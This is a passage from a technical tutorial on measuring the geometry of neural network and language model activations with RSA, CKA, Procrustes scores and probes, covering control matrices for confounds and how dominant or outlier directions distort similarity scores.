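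Unlike RSA, supervised multidimensional scaling selects a projection before measuring distances. It therefore shows which shapes can be read out linearly, as the regressions on belief states do, but not which shape best describes the raw distances. It can find both a circle and a line in the same activations, along different directions.

### The best candidate can change during training

Which geometry fits best also depends on when during training the activations are measured. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, a geometry based on shared meaning fit best at first, and one based on output labels fit best later. They repeated the comparison with two artificial languages that are more like natural ones.

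In the second language, each sentence has a subject and a verb, each from one of ten classes, and together they determine which of 100 classes the final word belongs to. Some verb classes are much more common than others, so the label-based theory no longer predicts equal distances, and the researchers adjusted its matrix accordingly. In the third language, brackets mark a tree structure, and the class of the final word depends on an earlier word selected by its position in the tree rather than in the sentence.

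The match with shared meaning again rose early and then declined in both the second and third languages. In the second language, wider networks reached a higher peak and then moved further towards the label-based geometry. In the third, the peak came later and the decline was weaker, especially in narrow networks with activations of 8 or 16 numbers. Groups of inputs with related meanings were still visible after 10,000 passes through the data.

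A simplified model without attention goes through the same two stages. It adds up one vector per input token and rescales the sum to length 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step moves inputs with shared attributes towards each other. They also prove that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the geometry depends only on the labels. Without the rescaling, the model ends with a geometry based on shared meaning instead.

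A measurement taken only at the start would therefore have favoured a different theory from one taken only at the end. The layer also matters, because the label-based geometry was generally strongest near the output, while shared meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. These networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so it is unclear how far a language model would progress towards the second stage.

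Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the input embeddings of two language models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, during training. Input embeddings are the vectors with which a model starts processing each token. Their match with word meaning and grammatical categories peaked after about 15% of training, but their match with a geometry that places words of similar frequency closer together kept growing.

### When no candidate wins

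If two candidates score about the same, the experiment may have been too weak to separate them, or neither may be right. To help decide, one can simulate distances from each candidate in turn, add as much noise as the real data contain, and count how often the candidate that generated the distances wins. If it wins only 60% of the time, the experiment is too weak, and the next step is to find conditions that separate the candidates better or to use more prompts. If it wins 98% of the time, usually by a wide margin, a tie in the real data suggests that the true geometry lies between the two. For example, months on a ring with a wide gap between December and January would partly match both a line and a ring.

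When all candidates score poorly, the next step depends on the noise ceiling. If the best score is close to the ceiling, improving the score requires more prompts. If the ceiling is much higher, the pairs with the largest errors may suggest a new candidate, which then needs testing on new data.

A low score can also be expected under the theory. Papadimitriou and Prince did not expect a matrix based only on parts of speech to correlate strongly with word embeddings, which also reflect meaning, frequency and much else. They therefore compared the score across training and against a baseline of random words, sorted into groups of the same sizes as one of their sets of verb classes. A score above this baseline is evidence that the embeddings reflect grammatical categories, but not that the embeddings are organised mainly by these categories.

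Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a network may keep several geometries for the same conditions and use different ones for different tasks. If so, more data from the same prompts would not identify a single best geometry. The test would be to vary the task and check whether the best candidate changes, as it did when the question about dates changed from who was first to who was born in spring.

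## Language models tested for structured knowledge of the world

Language models learn about the world from text, so a test of what they have learned must account for properties of the text. Activations for numbers might match the number line because a model represents quantity, or only because numerals such as "785" and "685" share two digits. Tests on syntax, colour, number and other domains therefore need predicted matrices for these simpler explanations as well as for the structure of the domain.

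### Early tests on syntax and colour

Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, tested whether BERT's activation for a verb depends on the verb's subject. Their conditions were 1,863 sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", each represented by the final-layer activation for "is" or "are". They built the predicted matrices from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. For each sentence, they joined the verb's GloVe vector to the vector for the subject, the other noun, or a random noun not in the sentence.

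The Spearman correlations were 0.52 for the subject, 0.48 for the other noun and 0.44 for the random noun. All three predictions include the verb, so only the differences between the correlations matter. The subject had more influence than the other noun even though it was farther from the verb. A second experiment, on pronouns, separated the effect of grammar from that of word order. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the second noun, and replacing "himself" with "him" makes it refer to the first. The prediction with the correct noun scored higher in both cases, though only by 0.02 and 0.01. The reported p-values are too small because the significance tests treat 100 heavily overlapping random samples of 200 sentences as independent.

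In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' activations for 18 colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances approximate perceived differences between colours. They placed each word at the average position of the colour chips that 51 people had given that name. To represent the words in the models, they put each one into the same 366 template sentences and averaged the activations for each word.

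Kendall's τ was 0.24 at BERT's best layer and averaged 0.19 across layers. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But fastText, which learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it, scored 0.23, and a table of how often each colour word occurs within three words of every other word scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT captures colour markedly better than simple text statistics do, but these RSA scores show almost no advantage over fastText, especially since BERT's 0.24 comes from the best of many layers.

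### Turning rival explanations into control matrices

Abdou and colleagues shuffled the conditions, which rules out chance but not a confound such as spelling, because shuffling breaks the activations' links to both spelling and the domain.

Month names show how a significant correlation can mislead. January and February share the ending "-uary", and September to December share "-ber". Suppose a network places names with the same ending at the same point and keeps all other pairs equally far apart. It has no information about the calendar, but its distances correlate at 0.39 with the chord matrix for the calendar circle. Only 84 of the 13,860 ways to distribute these endings over the months give a correlation at least that high, so the permutation test gives p = 0.006.

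The remedy is to build a matrix for the confound too:

| Rival explanation | Entry for conditions i and j | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Difference in frequency rank, or in log frequency | Ranks 1 and 3 are 2 apart |
| Word length | Difference in number of letters | "May" and "June" are 1 apart |
| Spelling | Edit distance, the fewest letters to insert, delete or replace | "June" and "July" are 2 apart |
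| Shared tokens | 1 − (tokens in both ÷ distinct tokens in either) | "New York" and "New Delhi" are 0.67 apart if each word is one token |
| Co-occurrence | 1 − cosine between the words' co-occurrence vectors | Two words with the same neighbours are 0 apart |
| Prompt format | 0 for the same template, 1 for different ones | A question and a list are 1 apart |

Co-occurrence vectors usually contain *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words appear together and how often they would if they were independent. This keeps common words such as "the" from dominating.

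With several control matrices, one fits both the predicted and the measured distances as weighted sums of the controls, then correlates the residuals. This is the partial correlation used to compare candidate geometries, extended to more than one competitor. For the months, leaving out the seven pairs with a shared ending is even simpler. In the imaginary network, all the remaining distances are equal, so the match with the calendar disappears.

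*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses matrices of this kind for word frequency, length, similarity in spelling and concreteness (how far a word refers to something one can perceive). The paper compares language models with people's choices of the odd word out, and attributes the agreement between models and people largely to concreteness. A general match between two sets of word distances can therefore come from a single property that the comparison was not meant to test.

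Some confounds are too closely tied to the hypothesis to correct for. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors for function words such as "the" stabilised earlier in training than those for words such as "cat". Function words are also the most frequent words, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which property is responsible. A control matrix can also remove some of the structure under test. June and July occur in similar contexts partly because they are adjacent months, so correcting for co-occurrence removes some of the calendar structure.

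Prompt format rarely needs a control matrix, because using the same templates for every condition prevents the problem.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

For numbers, the domain and the spelling predict different distances for many pairs. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the edit distance between the digit strings and with a logarithmic distance between the quantities. Apart from a tiny correction for zero, the latter is

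d(x,y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|) = 1 − smaller/larger

For example, 785 is 0.13 from 685 but only 0.01 from 791. By edit distance, it is one digit from 685 and two from 791.

Across the six models, quantity alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Edit distance therefore adds about 12 percentage points to what quantity explains. Each of these integers is a single token in all six models, so shared tokens cannot account for this addition. The models must have learned from text how the numbers are spelled, or something closely related.

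When Marjieh and colleagues wrote each number in programming notation for a string, as in `str(785)`, edit distance alone explained 31% of the variance, compared with 16% when they used the notation for an integer, as in `int(785)`. Even with the string notation, quantity was the better predictor on average.

To test Llama-3.1-8B's activations as well as its ratings, the researchers trained two linear probes on the activation at layer 25, just before the model gives its rating. One probe predicted the logarithmic distance between the two numbers in the prompt, and its output correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The other predicted edit distance, and its output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and at 0.53 with logarithmic distance. The researchers trained the probes on 9,500 pairs and tested them mostly on new pairs of the same numbers, so the results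 do not show that the probes would work for numbers absent from training.

This test also differs from RSA. Each activation belongs to a pair of numbers, so the probes show that the model has information about the distance between them just before it answers, but not that the activations for 685, 785 and 791, each presented alone, are arranged by size.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for an ordered arrangement of numbers in ordinary text, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They grouped numbers from web pages by order of magnitude and averaged the activations in each group. Linear probes partly predicted the order of magnitude of new examples (R² between 0.54 and 0.69). But it took four or five principal components to cover 90% of the variance in the averages, and a plot of the leading components showed no clear order. A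 model can therefore contain information about magnitude without arranging numbers along a visible line.

They also studied how deeply brackets are nested, from 0 to 10. One principal component explained more than 90% of the variance between the average activations for each depth, which they interpret as a one-dimensional arrangement. But in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the average for depth 0 pointed in a different one. If depth 0 were separate and all the other depths coincided, one component would explain all of the variance, but the distances between the averages would correlate at only 0.29 with those between evenly spaced points on a line. Comparing the distances with a predicted matrix would have tested the order of the depths directly.

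Bassi and Tomar's probes classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly but only 53% to 57% of new ones. The researchers suspect that the probes relied partly on which bracket character was present. A control matrix for bracket depth should therefore record how often each character occurs at each depth.

### Word meaning and a model's own associations

For word meaning in general, the predicted distances usually come from people's judgements. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked Pythia's input embeddings during training and found that the match with SimLex, one set of such judgements, was close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 steps.

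Another set of ratings separates words that are alike, such as "car" and "truck", from words that are merely related, such as "car" and "road". Pythia's final embeddings correlated at 0.56 with the ratings for similarity and at 0.21 with those for relatedness. For GloVe, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Words that often occur together are often related without being alike, so Pythia's weaker correlation with relatedness is some evidence that its embeddings do not simply record which words appear together.

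Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, derived the predicted matrix from the model's own behaviour instead. They asked each of eight language models to choose, from 16 candidates, the two words most closely related to a given noun. Each model did this 313 times per noun, enough to cover all the other words in a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns. Two nouns counted as similar if the model chose similar words for them. In a second task, each model freely named five associations for a noun, and did this 126 times per noun.

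The researchers compared these similarities with those between the nouns' residual-stream activations, after subtracting the average activation. The average Pearson correlations, over all layers, prompts and models, were:

| Source of the predicted similarities | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| fastText | 0.20 |
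| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The gap between the two tasks probably reflects how much data they provide about each pair of words. Free associations are spread over an open vocabulary, so two similar nouns may have few responses in common. A low RSA score can therefore result from measuring behaviour poorly, even if behaviour and activations are closely linked.

Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether the choices added model-specific information by predicting the similarities between activations for new words. FastText, BERT and the other seven models together explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. Most of the predictable part of a model's word geometry is therefore shared with other language models, and behaviour adds a little.

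Prompt format also affected the results. Activations from 50 natural sentences per noun had an average correlation of 0.35 with forced choices, and the best match was about 72% of the way through the layers. With short prompts that focused on the noun, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.46 and the best match was about 30% of the way through. A claim that word meaning resides in a particular layer would therefore depend on the experimenter's prompts.

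### Relations shared between domains

In their comparison of water words with temperatures, Cowley and colleagues took the reference matrix from the model's activations for the temperatures. They used the thermometer readings only to pair each water word with a temperature, not as predicted distances. A match therefore shows that the two domains have a similar arrangement in the model, but not that either one matches a physical scale.

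The test compared differences between words. Two differences that start or end at the same word are alike whatever that word means, so shuffling the words still gave an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.62 for the correct pairing.

The same problem is more serious for their comparison of professions, in which, for example, doctor, patient and clinic corresponded to lawyer, client and law firm. The correlation between medicine and law was 0.84, higher than the 0.62 for temperature, but with only six roles, about 15% of the shuffled pairings gave a correlation at least as high. Only two of the ten pairs of professions had correlations significantly above chance.

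As a control, Cowley and colleagues extracted the water words from texts that contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperatures from texts that contained no water words. As a second control, they repeated the test in Fahrenheit, where boiling water is paired with 212 instead of 100. The correlation was again 0.62, so shared digits are unlikely to explain the match. The match also held in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

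Shared vocabulary is another possible confound. The researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of each text, and a text about snow also mentions wintry things such as heavy coats. The correlation was already 0.56 at the earliest layer, where the average depends heavily on which words the text contains. A similarity matrix built from the texts' word counts would test this explanation.

The study also applied the method to three metaphors, with word pairs such as "attack" and "criticise" for war and argument, "digest" and "comprehend" for food and ideas, and "tiny" and "negligible" for size and importance. The vectors for war and argument had matching arrangements, as did those for size and importance. The match between food and ideas was fragile. At layer 10 it was no longer significant without "swallow" and "accept", the only pair whose vectors did not reliably make the model write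 about the intended concepts.

### What probes and RSA each miss

A linear probe can ignore every direction in activation space that doesn't help it, while RSA on full activations counts them all. Suppose a domain accounts for a share f of the variance between conditions, spread evenly over P directions, and unrelated features account for the rest, spread evenly over Q directions. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the squared distances in the full space correlate with those in the domain's own directions at

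r = (f/√P) / √(f²/P + (1 − f)²/Q)

If a domain occupies three directions and accounts for 10% of the variance, r is 0.54 when the remaining variance is spread over 100 directions and 0.20 when it is spread over ten. With enough training examples, a probe could decode the domain perfectly in both cases.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied realistic hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using facts that the models already got right. For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from an item's activation to its parent's, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan". They used the map's inverse to find a direction for each parent, then assigned each item to the parent whose direction matched best.

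The researchers estimated the maps from some branches and tested them on others. For places, they estimated the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy was 0.68 for places, 0.72 for organisms and 0.93 for organisations. Averaging the activations of each parent's children gave 0.41, 0.44 and 0.35. The maps worked best when restricted to 150 to 250 dimensions out of the model's 4,096, so RSA on the full space could easily give the hierarchy a low score.

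But correct parents do not establish that the activations have the shape of a tree. One could test for that shape by predicting the number of steps between places in the hierarchy. Two cities would be 2 steps apart if they are in the same country and 4 if they are in different countries of the same region. Sakata and colleagues did not test a matrix of such distances. They asked instead whether the five hierarchies resemble one another. RSA and CKA were unsuitable for that comparison because they require matched items, and the hierarchies contain items with no counterpart in the others, such as Japan in the hierarchy of organisms.

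They instead used persistent homology, which summarises the clusters and loops in a set of points at different scales and needs no such pairing. The average distance between the summaries was 1.88 for two hierarchies and 4.87 for a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. However, the points for the hierarchies had gone through the inverse maps, while those for the nouns came straight from the model, so the maps themselves may account for some of the similarity between the hierarchies.

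A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the geometry of the activations. Abdou and colleagues tested colour words with both representational similarity analysis and a linear map. Their linear-map score is the share of variance explained in the CIELAB coordinates minus the share explained after shuffling the colours.

| Source of the word vectors | RSA, Kendall's τ | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
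| Co-occurrence with adjacent words | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini, best layer | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-large, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The linear map scored about the same everywhere because of the study's design. The conditions were 330 colour chips, but each chip's vector was an average of the 18 word vectors, weighted according to how many people had used each word for that chip. As with the twelve months and 4,096 coordinates, a linear map can send these 18 vectors to any 18 points, so it can predict a chip's colour from how people named it, even if the word vectors are random. The shuffled control cannot detect this, because it also breaks the link between chips and names. Holding out whole colour words instead of chips would have been a better test.

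RSA avoids this problem because it fits no parameters, so it can still distinguish the word vectors with only 18 words. When a probe succeeds and RSA fails, one can use the probe to find a subspace, then apply RSA within it to held-out conditions. The score then applies to distances within that subspace, as in the regressions on belief states.

### Knowledge of the domain or statistics of the text

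Even with all these controls, a match between activations and a real domain has two possible explanations. The model may have learned the domain's structure and be able to apply it to new questions. Or the match may arise only because words with similar uses have similar activations, and their uses reflect the domain. Since everything in these models comes from text, the explanations differ mainly in whether the model has learned more than the similarities between words.

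The colour results fit the second interpretation, since fastText did about as well as BERT. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched perceptual space less well, and words that describe a wider variety of things matched it better, as one would expect if the geometry came from how people use the words. Pythia's distinction between similar and related words suggests something more refined than counting which words appear near each other, but it could still come from text statistics, because similar words such as "car" and "truck" can replace each other in many sentences.

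Researchers can separate the two interpretations by choosing conditions for which they predict different distances. London and New York are far apart on a map but often appear in the same texts, while two nearby villages may never appear together. With enough pairs of both kinds, the matrix of map distances would be nearly uncorrelated with the matrix of co-occurrence.

Another approach is to use the prompt to teach the model a structure that its training text could not contain. Park and colleagues did this with words arranged in arbitrary grids and rings. As the prompt got longer, the model chose valid next words more accurately while the matching geometry formed in its activations. Lepori and colleagues found that some models formed such a geometry early in the prompt and then partly lost it.

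These experiments rule out similarities learned from the training text as an explanation for the grid, but not similarities that arise within the prompt, because neighbours on the grid always appeared next to each other in the prompt. A stricter test could, for example, give each word's row and column in random order, so that neighbours on the grid would be no closer in the text than any other pair. If the activations still formed the grid, copying information from the preceding word could not explain it.

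## How a few high-variance directions can decide the score

Suppose a network's activations contain two uncorrelated features, an object's colour and shape, with variances 9 and 1. A theory that includes only colour gets a linear CKA of 0.994. A theory that correctly includes both features but gives them equal variance gets a lower score, 0.781.

These scores follow from the formula for CKA in terms of principal components, which weights each match between components by the product of their variances:

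colour only: 9 / √(9² + 1²) = 0.994

shape only: 1 / √(9² + 1²) = 0.110

both equally: (9 + 1) / (√(9² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 0.781

The theory with both features scores higher only if the larger variance is less than about 2.4 times the smaller. Other scores have the same problem. The table below uses four objects with the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate is colour and the second is shape.

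| Theory | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | RSA, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| Shape only | 0.110 | 0.316 | −0.44 |
| Both equally | 0.781 | 0.894 | 0.56 |

The RSA correlation for shape is negative because two objects that differ only in shape are 2 apart, while two that differ only in colour are 6 apart. A linear probe could still classify every object's shape correctly.

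### Scores that overlook small components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a layer can be deleted before a similarity index detects the loss. They removed the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the lowest-variance component, and compared the remainder with the original layer. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also used a linear probe on the remaining components to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any components were removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

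| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. It detected the deletions earliest, but it was also very sensitive to the random seed. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

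Ding and colleagues then checked how well each index tracked differences in probe accuracy. When they deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. When they compared layers at different depths, CKA did best, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks. Procrustes distance was close to the best in both the deletion and depth tests. However, probe accuracy measures the information available in a layer, and BERT may not use all of it.

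In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the similarity score rose, they checked which principal components of the recordings the artificial data had reproduced. CKA came close to its maximum while many lower-variance components were still missing. In one dataset, even when CKA was near 1, a decoder recovered the monkeys' task less well from the artificial data than from the recordings.

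They also derived what happens if one replaces a single component, k, with noise of the same variance:

CKA ≈ (sum of λᵢ² without component k) / (sum of all λᵢ²)

Procrustes similarity ≈ (sum of λᵢ without component k) / (sum of all λᵢ)

Replacing shape with noise in the example above lowers CKA only to 81/82, or 0.99, and Procrustes similarity to 0.90. Converting the Procrustes similarity to an angle and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.71, so this angular version is the most sensitive of the three to small components. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two indices together, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high angular Procrustes score.

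No single threshold marks a good score. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one set of recordings, but another set needed a score above 0.8. The order in which components appeared depended mainly on their variances. Random data with the same variances predicted this order well, so one can work out in advance which components a given score is likely to require. Cloos and colleagues caution that their results reflect the optimisation method as well as the similarity indices.

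### One unusual condition

A high-variance direction can also come from a single condition. "May" is a verb as well as a month, so a network might place the months on a perfect circle of radius 1 but shift May a distance c along a direction of its own. The CKA with the calendar circle is then

(72 + c²) / √(72 × (72 + 2c² + 0.84c⁴))

This is 0.93 for c = 2, 0.58 for c = 4 and 0.22 for c = 10. Without May, the score is 1.

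Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this result for any group of points that moves away from the rest. For a single condition i that moves very far, CKA with the original arrangement approaches

(|xᵢ|² / mean |x|²) × √P / (n − 1)

where xᵢ is the condition's original centred activation, P is the effective dimension of the original arrangement and n is the number of conditions. For May, the limit is √2/11, or 0.13. This is also the chance level for comparing a circle with a line, because the displacement of May eventually outweighs everything else. With 10,000 conditions and an effective dimension of 20, a single typical point can push the score below 0.001.

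Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by moving the activations for a whole class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original activations fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. They also retrained the network to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs almost the same. They could make all the layers look alike, make them all look different, or make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree, and accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, retraining had moved the activations for part of one class far from those for all the other images.

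These manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training often produces similar changes. But it is easy to check for an influential condition by leaving out each condition in turn and recomputing the score.

### A network that computes two features equally well

The colour and shape example assumes unequal variances. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that training can produce unequal variances even when a network computes both features equally well. They trained small networks to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both answers perfectly, and the two answers played the same part in the output.

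Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature for around 5%. With these shares, a theory that includes only the hard feature cannot score above about 0.10 on linear CKA, however the rest of the variance is distributed. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no trace of the hard one. When only those two components are kept, answers about the easy feature are still perfect, but answers about the hard feature are at chance.

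The unequal variances also make comparisons between networks misleading. In RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks that computed only hard features scored as less similar to one another than to networks that computed easy features of the same inputs. Cosine distances gave similar results to Euclidean ones.

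This is a problem for noise ceilings based on the agreement between training runs. A network that cannot solve the hard tasks could score above the ceiling for networks that solve them. Similarly, a theory may reach the ceiling and still miss something that every run computes.

#### Learning order and the many ways to compute XOR

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to two causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. The other is that the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

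The other cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. The simplest example is the XOR of two inputs. One network might compute it with a unit for "at least one input is 1" and a unit for "both inputs are 1", then subtract the second from the first. Another might use a unit for "only the first input is 1" and a unit for "only the second input is 1", then add them.

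| Inputs | First network | Second network | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both networks are always right, but the distances between activations in one correlate at −0.79 with those in the other, and their linear CKA is 0.2. The first network maps the two inputs with an XOR of 1 to the same point, while the second maps the two inputs with an XOR of 0 to the same point. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. A simple feature, such as the value of one input, doesn't allow two such different arrangements.

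To measure this effect, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance related to any of the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs, not only the variance related to the hard answer. The gap then disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, but not when it learned both features together.

#### How general the effect is

The variance a feature takes up depends on more than its difficulty. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, earlier answers generally took up more variance near the output, as did features with more possible values. For example, which noun is the subject took up more variance than whether it is singular or plural.

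There are exceptions. Image classifiers with residual connections favoured shape over colour when each picture showed one object, even though they learned colour first. Networks trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. In transformers that classified strings of brackets, nesting depth took up the most variance in the encoder, which processes the input, but the type of the first bracket took up the most just before the output. A theory about nesting could score well in the encoder and poorly just before the output. All these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models.

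Lampinen and colleagues shifted activations along each feature's direction, which reversed the corresponding answers without affecting the others and confirmed that the network used both features. But they knew which features to look for. *Representation biases* points out that researchers usually use methods that favour high variance to choose what to intervene on, so even a successful intervention can leave other features undiscovered. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case, because it lets a program compute with encrypted data, and no ordinary analysis of distances in that data would find the features the program uses.

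### Dominant coordinates in language models

In language models, one or a few coordinates can determine a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations each have 768 coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. One coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average similarity between two random words in the second-to-last layer of XLNet, and three coordinates supplied 97% in the last layer of GPT-2.

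A coordinate with a large but constant value pushes every cosine towards 1, and centring removes this effect. A coordinate that varies a lot between words also determines which words are similar, and centring doesn't fix that. Timkey and van Schijndel found both kinds of coordinate. When they removed the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. In BERT's second-to-last layer, the figure was 5%.

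These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the mismatch between the coordinates' influence on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller. An RSA score based on such activations could therefore largely reflect punctuation and position.

Newer models still have two kinds of extreme coordinates, which affect a comparison differently. *Massive activations* are huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the seventh layer adds them to the residual stream and the last two layers cancel them. In between, they are often several orders of magnitude larger than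 typical values.

Massive activations matter most when an experimenter averages over all the tokens of a prompt. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 100 for a prompt of ten tokens and about 50 for one of twenty. The distances between conditions then partly reflect prompt length. Leaving out the first token or using prompts of equal length prevents this. An experimenter who records only the last token should check whether it produces a massive activation in only some prompts.

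Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how a model normalises its activations, without making it worse at predicting text. Other changes to the architecture may not suppress them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier appeared inside that channel.

The other form is the *outlier dimension*, a coordinate that is extreme for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between 4 and 38 of them in the last layers of eight models, each with several thousand coordinates. Unlike the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet, most of these affected the output considerably. Setting 12 of them to zero in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lowered its next-word prediction accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%, and doing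 the same to 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random coordinates made almost no difference. In a Gemma and an OPT model, removing the outliers had little effect. The outliers mainly promote common words such as "the".

How much a few directions dominate also depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that one or two principal components account for at least half of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B show no such concentration. Centring may remove some of the dominance. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that in models with the Qwen3 architecture, the largest outliers late in training come mostly from a shared average. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which groups similar layers to compress a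 model, finds cosine similarity unusable for this in 4 of 13 models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, and uses linear CKA for those. An experimenter should therefore check the variances in the layer under study rather than rely on results from another model.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table shows what four treatments do to linear CKA in the colour and shape example.

| Treatment of the activations | Colour only | Shape only | Both equally |
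|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.994 | 0.110 | 0.781 |
| Standardise, one feature per coordinate | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Standardise, features mixed across coordinates | 0.994 | 0.110 | 0.781 |
| Whiten | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Remove the top component | 0 | 1 | 0.707 |

*Standardising* subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found it the most successful remedy they tested. It brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements in almost every layer, and the last layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, did about as well as the middle ones. But it works only if the dominant direction lies along a coordinate. If the network stores (colour + shape)/√2 in one coordinate and (colour − shape)/√2 in the other, both have a variance of 5, and standardising only changes the overall scale. Standardising also amplifies coordinates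 that contain only noise. When there are few conditions, the standard deviations should come from a large sample of other text.

*Whitening* rescales the principal components instead of the coordinates, so that each has a variance of 1. It works for any mixture of the features, but like CCA, it needs many more conditions than dimensions. With twelve months in 4,096 dimensions, it places all the months equally far apart, whatever the network has learned. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this, but it won't reduce the influence of a strong feature such as colour if the feature stays the same across prompts.

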